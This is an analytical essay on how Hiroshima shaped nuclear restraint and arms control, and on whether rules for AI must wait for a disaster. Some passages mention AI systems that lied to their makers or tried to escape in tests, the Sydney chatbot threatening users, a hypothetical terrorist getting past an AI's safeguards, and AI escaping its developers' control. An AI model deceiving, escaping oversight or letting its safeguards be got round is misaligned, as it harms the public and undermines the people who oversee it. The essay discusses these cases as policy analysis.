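In her account, the bombing did not create this belief straight away. Most American leaders saw Hiroshima as a continuation of the wartime bombing of cities, and the US Air Force planned to use atomic bombs on cities in the next war too. The other precedent was poison gas, which armies had mostly left unused in the Second World War, and officials worried that people would put the bomb in the same category. In 1946 Harvey Bundy, a former aide to Stimson, wrote that the bomb had been set to explode high up so that nobody could accuse the United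 States of using poison. The historian Barton Bernstein doubts this explanation, because officials had hardly thought about radioactivity before Hiroshima.

Truman's reaction is the best evidence that the destruction itself mattered. On 10 August 1945, after seeing reports and photographs of the damage, he ordered a halt to further atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that "the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible". He also had a practical reason to stop, because Japan had offered to surrender that day. None of the official papers on international control that autumn cited the deaths as a reason for it.

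Truman still had the victims in mind after the war. He refused to give the military custody of the bomb, explaining that "it is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". During the Korean War he quickly rejected advice to use it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Least Abhorrent Choice* (2010).

The failed UN talks may have helped too. The November 1945 declaration referred to "weapons adaptable to mass destruction", a phrase Vannevar Bush had drafted and later said was mainly meant to cover germ weapons. The UN repeated the phrase when it created the atomic commission, and in 1948 another UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a category that included atomic bombs. Tannenwald thinks this made it harder to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

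Eisenhower's government tried to do that. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, said in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Both men knew what had happened at Hiroshima, so knowing about the destruction was not enough to produce the restraint Truman showed. Tannenwald herself thinks the taboo might not have developed if Eisenhower had been president first.

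By the late 1950s they had largely given up. Dulles told colleagues in 1957 that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, it would "be cast as a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". Franck and his colleagues had made almost the same comparison in June 1945, in the sentence the censor inked over. They had expected the first attack to damage America's reputation, but that damage seems to have become a serious constraint only about ten years later.

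Tannenwald credits much of this change to a worldwide protest movement that spread after Bravo and held its largest protests over fallout. In the mid-1950s, American polls began to show majority support for never using nuclear weapons first. If Hiroshima had been the main cause, this shift would probably have come earlier, perhaps after Hersey's 1946 article.

### The survivors

The survivors had little chance to influence anyone under the occupation's censorship. People in Hiroshima broke occupation rules when they held the first open rally for the abolition of atomic weapons in October 1949. In 1956, two years after the Bravo test, survivors from Hiroshima and Nagasaki founded a national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo. It campaigned for medical help and for abolition, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

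The survivors' influence on governments is difficult to measure. Tannenwald concentrates on American decisions and says little about survivors beyond mentioning the 1949 rally. They may have mattered more in keeping the memory alive than in any single decision. On the fortieth anniversary of the bombings, the physicist Alvin Weinberg described a "gradual sanctification of Hiroshima", with commemorations that reminded him of major religious holidays. He believed the bombing had saved lives, and he also thought this sanctification was one of the most hopeful developments of the nuclear era, though he admitted he could not prove it was happening.

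### Deterrence as the rival explanation

A simpler explanation for the restraint is that leaders have feared retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, accepted this for the United States and the Soviet Union, since either could have destroyed the other. If this fear is the main reason, Hiroshima matters much less, because tests had shown both sides what a hydrogen bomb could do.

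But deterrence doesn't easily explain why nuclear weapons went unused in wars against countries that had none. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Schelling could not recall any public discussion of the Soviet Union using them there. He thought a convention against their use had developed and grew stronger with every year that nobody broke it. In 1964 Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the atom against another, as though that record were itself a reason to continue.

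The US decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea is weaker evidence of a tradition of non-use than it seems. The Soviet Union, which supported North Korea and China, already had the bomb, and the United States had other military reasons not to use its own. Schelling did not recall anyone in the US government worrying much at the time about breaking a tradition of non-use.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, also prefers the word "tradition". He thinks leaders have held back mostly out of prudence, including the worry that using the bomb once would encourage others to use it. If someone did use it, a tradition based on prudence, as Sagan describes, could collapse quickly, while a taboo, as Tannenwald describes, might survive and even get stronger. Neither prediction has been tested.

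Tannenwald replies that leaders themselves talked about a taboo. Dulles's remarks are good evidence for her view because he disliked the taboo and had no reason to invent an obstacle to his own policy. But he was responding to other people's moral objections, not his own. A leader can hold back out of prudence because the public or the country's allies would be horrified, so the taboo and prudence can both explain the same decision. This means Hiroshima could affect leaders who felt no horror about it themselves.

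### Would Americans approve of another Hiroshima?

If restraint depends partly on the public, it matters what the public would accept in a war. In July 2015 Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to recreate the choice of 1945 in a survey. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* reports a representative sample of 620 Americans.

Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes a survey in which people read an invented news story. In the story, Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war. In one version, the strike would kill 2 million Iranian civilians and the invasion might kill 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% said they would approve of the strike.

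Almost half of people preferred the strike to the invasion, but 59% would have approved of the strike after the president ordered it, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. A president who expects approval afterwards may not need much support beforehand.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) concluded that Americans had not developed a moral taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians. More respondents approved of a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians than of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million. This could be because they disliked nuclear weapons or because they disliked the higher death toll, and these two results can't show which.

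These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Tannenwald's argument, in which nuclear use has become almost unthinkable. They are less damaging to the claim that leaders and institutions feel constrained, which most of her evidence concerns. Sagan and Valentino think their survey underestimates support for a strike because it could not recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. But respondents also knew that nobody would die because of their answers, which may have made it easier to choose the strike.

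The survey also shows that people's opinions of a past attack are a poor guide to whether they would accept another. In a separate 2015 poll, only 46% of Americans thought the bombing of Japan had been right, down from the 85% who approved in August 1945. Yet a majority in Sagan and Valentino's survey accepted a similar attack when it was weighed against American soldiers' lives.

### A treaty, restraint on use, or fewer bombs

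The evidence that Hiroshima's destruction made leaders less willing to use the bomb is stronger than the evidence that it produced a treaty or limited how many bombs they built. Truman said that the deaths made him unwilling to use the bomb again, and Japanese memories of Hiroshima probably strengthened the protests over fallout that later constrained Eisenhower. The evidence is still only moderate, because fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint between the superpowers, and the protests also had a more recent cause.

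Some of that restraint worked without a treaty. In the 1960s both superpowers spent heavily on non-nuclear forces in Europe, which would have been useless if every war there was bound to become nuclear. Schelling considered this unwritten understanding the most important one on arms between them before the Soviet collapse, except possibly the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

The case that Hiroshima led to any of the four agreements is weak. The much later 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has the clearest link to Hiroshima, because its preamble refers to the suffering of the survivors. No country with nuclear weapons took part in negotiating it.

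There is even less sign that the destruction limited the number of weapons. Truman hated the idea of using the bomb again, but he started an immense build-up, and the world's arsenals kept growing until the 1980s. He could do both because many people came to believe that a large arsenal was the best way to keep anyone from using the bomb.

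## Who says that AI rules will have to wait for a disaster, and who disagrees?

By 2026, people arguing about how to govern AI were citing Hiroshima and Chernobyl as evidence that governments act on a dangerous technology only after something terrible happens. Someone who says that AI rules will have to wait for a disaster may mean any of three things:

1. A disaster will probably come before strong rules do. This is a forecast.
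2. Strong rules cannot come without a disaster. This makes the disaster necessary.
3. A disaster would bring good rules. This makes the disaster sufficient.

Someone can easily believe the first claim without the others. They might expect a serious accident within a year and a treaty in ten, and still think the accident won't speed up the treaty. The second claim matters more for what people should do now, because if it is true, anyone campaigning for a treaty today can at best prepare for later, and if the third is true, they have little need to prepare.

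The second claim also depends on what counts as strong rules. The European Union finished its AI Act in 2024, although no AI disaster had forced it to act. People who think a disaster is necessary usually have in mind rules that both the United States and China would accept, with binding limits on the most advanced AI.

### Cooper's comparison with Hiroshima

As UK foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper published an essay on 6 July 2026 in the magazine of Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. Cooper (2026), in *Britain’s place in the new world order*, listed AI among the threats to Britain, along with economic coercion, climate change and geopolitical instability. According to Bernama's *UK's Cooper*, she wrote that governments reached international agreement on nuclear technology only once Hiroshima had shown the world its "terrifying power", and that they could not afford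 to wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before acting on AI.

The first of these sentences describes what happened once, with one technology. The second makes sense only if governments can act on AI before a disaster, so Cooper can't think that a disaster is necessary. But her history makes her appeal less persuasive, because if governments had to see a ruined city before they would control the bomb, it is unclear why a warning would lead them to control AI. One answer is that the governments of 1945 had no earlier example to learn from. Another is that the history is less simple than she suggests, since the first major nuclear agreement came twelve years after Hiroshima and each of the main agreements had a more recent cause.

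Cooper thought Britain could help build a consensus on AI, as it had on nuclear safety after the war, starting from the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. She wanted the United States and China to take part, according to *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026).

Cooper seems to have been thinking mainly of people misusing AI. Her sentence about Hiroshima ended with the fear of nuclear technology falling "into the wrong hands", and she spoke to the Guardian about hostile states, criminal groups and terrorists. GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules* includes these remarks, but its headline presents her point about when to act as one about how big the danger is. Others in the debate are more afraid of an AI that nobody controls. A terrorist attack using AI might lead to rules against misuse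 but leave that danger unaddressed.

### Who expects a disaster first

The most confident forecaster is the historian Timothy Garton Ash, who wrote in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026) that he had no idea how likely AI was to wipe out humanity but was sure that the chance of "some disaster" was over 90%. He gave no date or minimum size and described the range of possible disasters as enormous, so his claim is weaker than it seems, and even a long power cut might count.

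He also quoted Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency. She expected a "very significant event" affecting critical infrastructure, probably within four to six months. Garton Ash published this on 23 August, so the six months will end by late February 2027. In July, Bernama reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI-powered cyberattacks could be just months away.

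People who expect a disaster before strong rules must believe that the rules will be slow to come, as well as that a disaster is likely. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed case that the rules will be slow, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. They wrote that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty because it can regulate them at home, and that China will not accept outsiders inspecting its companies' confidential models and training methods. They also wrote that smaller countries want access to the technology and fear that strict rules would cost them investment.

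Governments also have far less money and expertise than AI companies. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Regulators lack the staff and computers to test the most advanced models themselves, so they depend largely on what developers choose to tell them.

### Who thinks a disaster is necessary

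Wilkinson and colleagues come close to saying that a disaster is necessary. They write that rapid progress towards global rules "may only become possible" once the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore, and that breaking the deadlock will "likely" take a significant disruption. Garton Ash left out these qualifications when he summarised them as arguing that it will take a major crisis.

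Wilkinson and colleagues' evidence supports, at most, their hedged claim that international regimes have "rarely" come from foresight alone. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and mentioned Chernobyl and the September 11 attacks more briefly. All of these cases begin with a crisis, so they can show what governments do after one, but not that governments never act without one. Showing that would require looking at rules made in quieter times. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial exception to the pattern of rules following crises. No nuclear disaster came shortly before it, and governments were mostly worried about which countries would get the bomb next, but everyone negotiating it knew about Hiroshima.

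Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, says the unnamed head of an AI company told him that governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, this person saw such a disaster as the best case, because the alternative was that governments would never step in.

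Some reports attribute this view to Russell himself. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* paraphrases him as saying that only a disaster on that scale could jolt world leaders into acting, but in the words it quotes, he is repeating what the company head said. Russell himself advised governments to recognise the risks early and set an acceptable level for each, which would be pointless if he thought they could not act before a disaster.

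A company head knows a lot about how governments treat AI companies, so the opinion deserves some weight. But believing that nobody will stop AI before a disaster also gives people a reason to keep building it, even if they consider it dangerous. According to Noema, company heads are also under pressure to carry on, because a company that held back its next system until it had solved the problem of control would go out of business, and its investors would fire the person in charge.

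### Who thinks the rules can come first

On the day Cooper's essay appeared, the law professor Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who had both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, published an article about UN talks on AI opening in Geneva. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argued that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. They proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which would collect evidence, support common standards for testing AI and reporting incidents, and help governments learn to regulate it.

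Chesterman and Hall did not want to wait for Washington and Beijing. Willing countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could start the agency, and the United States and China would become indispensable only "in the long run". This is a sensible way around the deadlock, but it works partly because Chesterman and Hall ask for less. Their agency would not license every model or force an American or Chinese company to stop. They may be right that countries can create such an agency without a disaster, while the company head is right that binding limits will need one.

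In a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, former UK defence secretary Des Browne (2026) went much further and called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks governments will get only one chance, and that all of them should in principle be able to agree to a ban because no state gains from an uncontrollable technology that could wipe out humanity.

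Franck and his colleagues made much the same argument about atomic war in June 1945, but in the 1946 talks governments that all feared such a war still refused each other's terms. Browne's argument is stronger than the Franck Report's in one respect, because a country can win a war with atomic bombs but would gain nothing from an AI that escaped its control. But a government that expects to keep control will still expect to gain, and it may want superintelligence for the same reasons that Stalin wanted the bomb.

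### Why a disaster might not bring good rules

Garton Ash called the Chatham House paper too optimistic. He feared that "even an AI Hiroshima" would not bring people together enough, because companies would still compete for profit, and the United States and China for power. Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim that a disaster would be enough either. They write that crises often produce rules of some kind but have not reliably produced good ones. They disagree with Garton Ash about how much a crisis could weaken opposition to rules, and neither side has an AI disaster to cite as evidence.

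Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, made a different objection in May 2025 in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*. Other people who worried about AI kept telling her that they just had to hope for warning shots. She found this callous. She also thought it would not work, because people recognise a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean.

To show this, Elmore imagined an AI that runs the machines in intensive care wards and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and one victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some might start a debate about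 whether hospitals should have kept those patients alive. People would worry less the next time an AI did something similar, because they had heard it before.

The story is invented, and investigators might find the cause sooner than she supposes. But the interviews with Americans in 1946 support her general point, since most people knew about the atomic bomb but had little idea what to do about it.

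Elmore's own example of a successful warning shot is ChatGPT, which changed her mind without a disaster. She knew enough linguistics to have strong opinions about what would be hard for computers, so when she saw one hold a conversation, she concluded that AI would surpass people in her lifetime. Within months she had left her job and founded her group. Henry Stimson also feared the bomb before anyone had exploded one. Both had spent years acquiring the background that made news of what these technologies could do alarming, which most people will not do.

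### Disasters that point to the wrong danger

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A page in its online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, answers "Maybe". It argues that a superintelligence that wanted to kill people would not make a clumsy attempt that they could survive and learn from, so any disaster that could serve as a warning will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.

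But people may then draw conclusions about weak AI. The supplement imagines a terrorist who gets past an AI's safeguards and uses it to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was bad people, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Or they could claim that the terrorist succeeded only because the AI was too stupid to notice the trick, and that a smarter one would solve the problem. In both cases the disaster would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares most want to stop.

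Yudkowsky and Soares also give two historical examples. Before COVID-19, some experts already worried about laboratories that made viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought even a small chance of that should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to end public funding for such work, but countries were coordinating little or not at all. The subject had also become more political, which may have made a ban harder.

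Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the September 11 attacks. The United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and saw an opportunity. The two writers think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if enough of them were ready beforehand. But companies that want fewer restrictions and governments that want to race ahead can also prepare, and if the disaster is confusing, they can all explain it as they like.

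### Gwern's objection to the idea itself

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Two people can watch the same event, and one will see a narrow escape and the other a small fault that engineers can easily fix. In Gwern's view, people who promise to take the danger seriously after a warning shot are promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them.

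Gwern was writing about Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2023. It threatened some of its users, but they knew it could not carry out its threats. People found this funny and set Sydney's messages to music, and Microsoft adjusted the chatbot. After that, similar behaviour was no longer news. Gwern compares this with the near misses of the Cold War, which some people cite as proof that nuclear war was close and others as proof that it was never going to happen.

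The looser definition of a warning shot, as an event that could move people to act, avoids this circular reasoning because one can identify the event first and then ask whether anyone acted on it. But Gwern is still right that the event will not settle the argument by itself, especially when nobody gets hurt. A disaster with many deaths would be harder to dismiss, though Elmore's hospital story suggests that people could still disagree about the cause.

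### The case for preparing

People who want to prepare for warning shots can accept most of these objections. They first reply that partial failures are likely because AI's abilities are jagged, meaning it is far better at some tasks than at others that look no harder. An AI might be good enough at hacking to break into a power company but too poor at predicting people to avoid getting caught. The supplement assumes that an AI able to do great harm would also know when to wait. That may be true of a superintelligence, but a very uneven AI could do serious and visible damage well before a superintelligence exists.

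This unevenness makes a useful warning more likely, but it could also let companies present each failure as a gap they will soon fill.

The second reply is that the chance to act after a disaster is short, so governments should have rules ready to use. Wilkinson and colleagues borrow the political science idea of a "focusing event", a rare, highly visible shock that draws attention to a problem and weakens resistance to change. In their account, whether anything good follows depends on four things: whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has recognised authority to act, whether institutions exist to act through, and whether the main players want the same thing.

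| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20, which all faced the same danger | Stricter rules for banks and a new international board to watch for risks, with little say for poorer countries |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A new British cybersecurity centre, but no international body with authority over the problem | Changes in how Britain handles cyberattacks, and very little internationally |
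| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization and its emergency procedures | Mostly separate national responses |

The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the weak international response on the lack of any institution prepared to lead it. COVID-19 fits their argument less well, because the World Health Organization had existed for decades and countries still acted separately. Existing institutions may help only when powerful countries want to use them.

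Wilkinson and colleagues recommend steps including draft treaties, agreed limits on unacceptable risks, emergency powers for government AI institutes, ways to shut down a model quickly, and private lines of communication between rival governments. According to the recommendations on Chatham House's website, crises tend to activate existing arrangements and seldom create new ones. If that is right, Chesterman and Hall's agency would be useful even to people who think the pair are too hopeful about acting before a disaster.

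Vannevar Bush and James Conant drafted an inspection plan before Hiroshima, but the 1946 talks on international control still failed, which shows that preparation can fall far short. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that Washington and Moscow wanted different things. They think the best prospects come from a crisis that hurts all the major powers in similar ways, as the financial crisis did. Drafting a treaty in advance cannot ensure that a disaster will affect the powers this way.

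Elmore and the supplement also call for preparation, so they disagree with those who merely hope. Elmore would focus on persuading the public. Because nobody can predict which disaster will come, she wants people to learn a simple position, that developers should pause the most advanced AI until it is safe. Wilkinson and colleagues concentrate on officials and treaties. Each approach depends on the other, since officials are unlikely to get a draft treaty adopted if voters mistake an AI disaster for an ordinary power cut.

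Some people hope that AI accidents will teach engineers, rather than voters, as plane crashes have taught investigators how to make flying safer. The supplement makes a good case that engineers would learn less from AI accidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could trace it to probable causes, such as worn insulation on a wire, because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. Nobody can yet analyse an AI's behaviour in that way. Companies usually retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, so they learn much less about why it happened.

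### People who doubt that a catastrophe is possible

All these arguments assume that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some writers reject that. The political scientist Nicholas Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying but says that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Such sceptics could still support strict rules against the harms that AI already causes.

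Some sceptics go further and treat the danger as theoretical until something happens. Gwern describes people who say they will care about AI deception once an AI deceives someone. According to the supplement, people similarly argued around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and the supplement calls the response "a collective shrug".

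Sceptics make the fair reply, which the supplement partly concedes, that many of those tests were artificial, that the AIs misbehaved only some of the time, and that they may have been acting out a role. It is reasonable to give more weight to what AI does in ordinary use. But someone who will accept only an actual disaster as evidence is betting that the first one will be small enough to recover from. That is a good bet if small disasters come before large ones, but a terrible one if the supplement is right that the most dangerous AI will give no warning.

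People might also react too strongly. One reader of Elmore's essay, who put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million, pointed out that people seem to mind deaths caused by self-driving cars much more than deaths caused by human drivers. The reader expected this to delay the cars and cost lives. If catastrophe is that unlikely, strict rules passed after a frightening accident could do more harm than the accident.

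## How far does the parallel between Hiroshima and an AI disaster hold?

Hiroshima meets most of the conditions that one group of writers has set for a useful AI warning shot, and the 1946 talks failed anyway. But the United States destroyed the city deliberately, with a bomb that worked as intended. Most people who discuss AI disasters mean an accident, or an attack that the AI's makers did not want. Hiroshima is a poor guide to such disasters, though it is a better guide to what might follow a successful military use of AI.

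### Eight conditions for a warning that works

The 2026 LessWrong essay on AI warning shots lists eight conditions an event must meet to lead to effective action against superintelligence. Its writers think superintelligence built with today's knowledge would kill everyone, and they want governments to halt its development now. They wrote the list to persuade people not to wait for a warning, which gives them a reason to judge events strictly.

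They grade types of AI disaster as pass, fail or uncertain on each condition. They do not grade Hiroshima, but their definitions fit it well enough if we replace AI with the atomic bomb.

| Condition | What it requires | Hiroshima | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Pass | By June 1945 the bomb was nearly ready and official advisers wanted to use it on Japan |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Pass | Only one country had atomic bombs, and it had very few |
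| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Pass | One bomb had destroyed a city, though few people abroad saw the injuries |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to share a moment | Pass | The attack and the first news of the bomb came on the same day |
| Unexpected | It is well outside what people thought plausible | Pass for the public, fail for insiders | Most people had never heard of the project, but Truman knew about it and Stalin had spies in it |
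| Attribution | People believe that the technology caused it | Pass | The US government announced the cause itself |
| Backlash | People turn against the technology | Uncertain | The bomb frightened many people but also seemed to have won the war |
| Response available | A well-formed policy exists, with well-placed advocates | Uncertain | Bush and Conant had sketched inspections in secret, but a detailed plan took until March 1946 |

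Hiroshima's passing the first two tests, likelihood and timeliness, tells us little. Any event looks likely once it has happened. Whether Hiroshima was timely depends on what the warning was supposed to prevent. It came early enough to help prevent an atomic war, but too late to stop Stalin from starting a bomb project, because he already had one.

The result for surprise matters more. According to the essay, an event has to surprise people to make them re-examine their beliefs. In 1945 the people with the most power over the bomb were among the least surprised by it. The attack could still have influenced them through public pressure, but most Americans approved of the bombing and wanted to keep the bomb secret.

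The backlash condition best explains what went wrong. The writers say that an event can fail as a warning if it makes further investment look worthwhile. Hiroshima did this in the United States, where people credited the bomb with ending the war, and in the Soviet Union, where Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks later.

The essay's closest parallel is military AI. About 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to find targets. Image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. The essay calls a backlash against military AI "quite a stretch", since the armed forces see large gains and no clear drawback. It suggests that new AI weapons might cause a backlash only among governments that are behind in AI and have good enough intelligence to know how far behind they are. The Soviet government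 of 1945 was in that position with the bomb, and it decided to build its own.

The list also seems to lack a condition about whether rival governments could accept the same terms. All eight conditions concern the event or a society's readiness to act on it. If Hiroshima had met all eight in the United States, Truman might have made a more generous offer, but Stalin would probably still have wanted a bomb. When one country cannot remove a danger alone, an available response has to be one that its rivals might sign.

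### A pandemic and a cyberattack

The essay is less hopeful about the AI disasters that people mention most often. The table summarises its discussion of two of them. The essay leaves out the last condition because that condition depends on preparation, not on the type of event.

| Condition | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and timely | Plausible, but coping with the disease could leave governments no time to govern AI | Plausible, since hackers have already hit power and fuel supplies without AI |
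| Visceral | Pass | "A relatively easy pass" |
| Sudden | Pass | Doubtful, because people may get used to attacks |
| Unexpected | Pass | Doubtful, unless the damage or the AI's skill is extraordinary |
| Attribution | A major problem | Fairly easy |
| Backlash | Unlikely | Unlikely at first |

A pandemic would be hard to trace to AI. Scientists have not settled where the 1918 influenza or COVID-19 began. Showing that an AI had helped would be harder still, because a germ designed with its help might look natural. The AI company might have kept no record of the conversation if its filters had not flagged it. The attacker could also have split the work among several accounts, or used a model that anyone can download.

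Even a disaster with a clear cause might not lead countries to act. By the essay's figures, COVID-19 led to between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Countries have since done surprisingly little to protect themselves from the next pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning the air in buildings. They would also want AI's help in fighting a new disease, which makes a backlash against AI less likely.

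A cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI but might impress people less. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, was technically simpler and reached only the billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. According to the essay, people notice disruption to their daily lives more than an attack's sophistication.

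The obvious response to an AI cyberattack is to buy AI for defence. Anthropic made this case in 2025 after it partly disrupted a hacking campaign that used its own model, Claude. It wrote that the abilities the hackers had used also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". This may be true, but it also shows how an attack can increase demand for the technology behind it. The writers think people might stop accepting the argument if serious disruption went on for long enough.

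### A weapon that worked

The Hiroshima bomb did what its makers intended, so the United States had no fault to investigate. Japan surrendered nine days after the bombing, and anyone who wanted to keep the weapon could point to that result. Other governments learned that the bomb was worth copying.

Unlike a successful weapon, an accident shows that the owners of a technology cannot fully control it, and the owners usually suffer too. This should make the technology less attractive, at least until someone claims to have fixed it. An accident is therefore more likely to produce a backlash, though the backlash may lead only to repairs.

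An AI disaster could be an accident, in which an AI escapes its developers' control and kills people. An army using AI to win a battle in an afternoon would be much closer to Hiroshima, and other armies would want the same system. The LessWrong essay reports that Ukraine's General Staff already credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent, and it predicts that the public will want such robots for its own soldiers. Truman similarly defended the atomic bomb by saying it had saved Allied lives.

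A terrorist attack using AI would be a mixed case, because the AI would have done what the terrorist wanted but not what its developer intended. Governments would have little reason to give up the AI, since they would not have learned that it was dangerous when they controlled it themselves.

Accidents might still fail to slow a race between rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a mathematical model in which each player compares the value of leading the race with the value of following. A disaster does the same harm, D, to both players, whoever causes it. In simplified form, leading is worth a large prize minus D, and following is worth a small prize minus D. D cancels out of the comparison, so only the difference between the prizes matters. A warning shot may convince everyone that D is larger than they thought, but both players still want to lead.

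In the model, a warning shot can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own odds are better than its rival's. If each believes it is the more careful one, then the worse a disaster would be, the more important it seems to keep the rival from winning. The warning helps only if it is severe enough to bring in new rules, such as making whoever causes a disaster liable for it, so that the two players would no longer face the same losses.

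The cost of a disaster, D, cancels out only under the strong assumption that a disaster is about equally likely whoever leads. If racing makes a disaster more likely, both sides gain by slowing down together, and a larger D gives them more reason to do so. They would still need a way to check on each other, which was also a problem in 1946. The model also fits Hiroshima badly because the cost of the bombing fell on Japan, not on the two rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union would have shared such a cost only in a later atomic war.

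### Chernobyl and the two conventions of 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material spread across Europe. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency decided to have government experts draft two agreements, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident. One requires states to tell others about a nuclear accident, and the other sets out how they can ask for help. The notification agreement came into force a month later.

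The negotiations after Chernobyl are the best evidence that an accident can lead to quick international agreement. The lawyer Norbert Pelzer assesses them in detail in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). He calls the speed outstanding, since 62 states finished negotiating in about a month, but he is much less impressed by what they agreed to.

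The duty to notify applies only if radiation crosses or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. Pelzer points out that the state where the accident happened judges whether these conditions are met. He describes the result as "obligations for the willing only". In 1986 the Soviet government maintained that Chernobyl had released nothing harmful to other countries. He thinks that if the convention had already existed, Moscow would probably have stayed silent without breaking it.

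The convention on assistance requires even less. A state asked for help decides whether it can provide any, and on what terms (IAEA, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*). Pelzer notes that states could have done this without a treaty, and that the IAEA's own draft had been stronger. Article 11 of the notification convention also lets states opt out of binding arbitration (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Many states joined because the conventions required so little of them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations.

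The negotiators worked quickly in 1986 partly because they could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985. The agency had discussed emergency assistance since 1958, but in the 1960s it gave up on a general treaty as unattainable. Interest revived after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, and the guidelines followed. The negotiators' head start supports the essay's condition that a response should be available beforehand. It also shows the condition's limits, because preparation made an agreement faster without making it strict.

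More demanding rules took longer. Governments did not adopt a convention with international safety benchmarks for nuclear plants until 1994. Pelzer also links Chernobyl to decisions by Sweden, Germany and Belgium to phase out nuclear power, but the laws he cites date from 1997 to 2003, so other events could also have influenced them.

The American plan of 1946 and the 1986 conventions must have had different outcomes partly because they demanded different amounts from governments. The 1946 plan asked governments to hand over their dangerous atomic plants, while the conventions asked for little more than notification of an accident. The two cases are therefore not enough to show that accidents lead to treaties and weapons do not.

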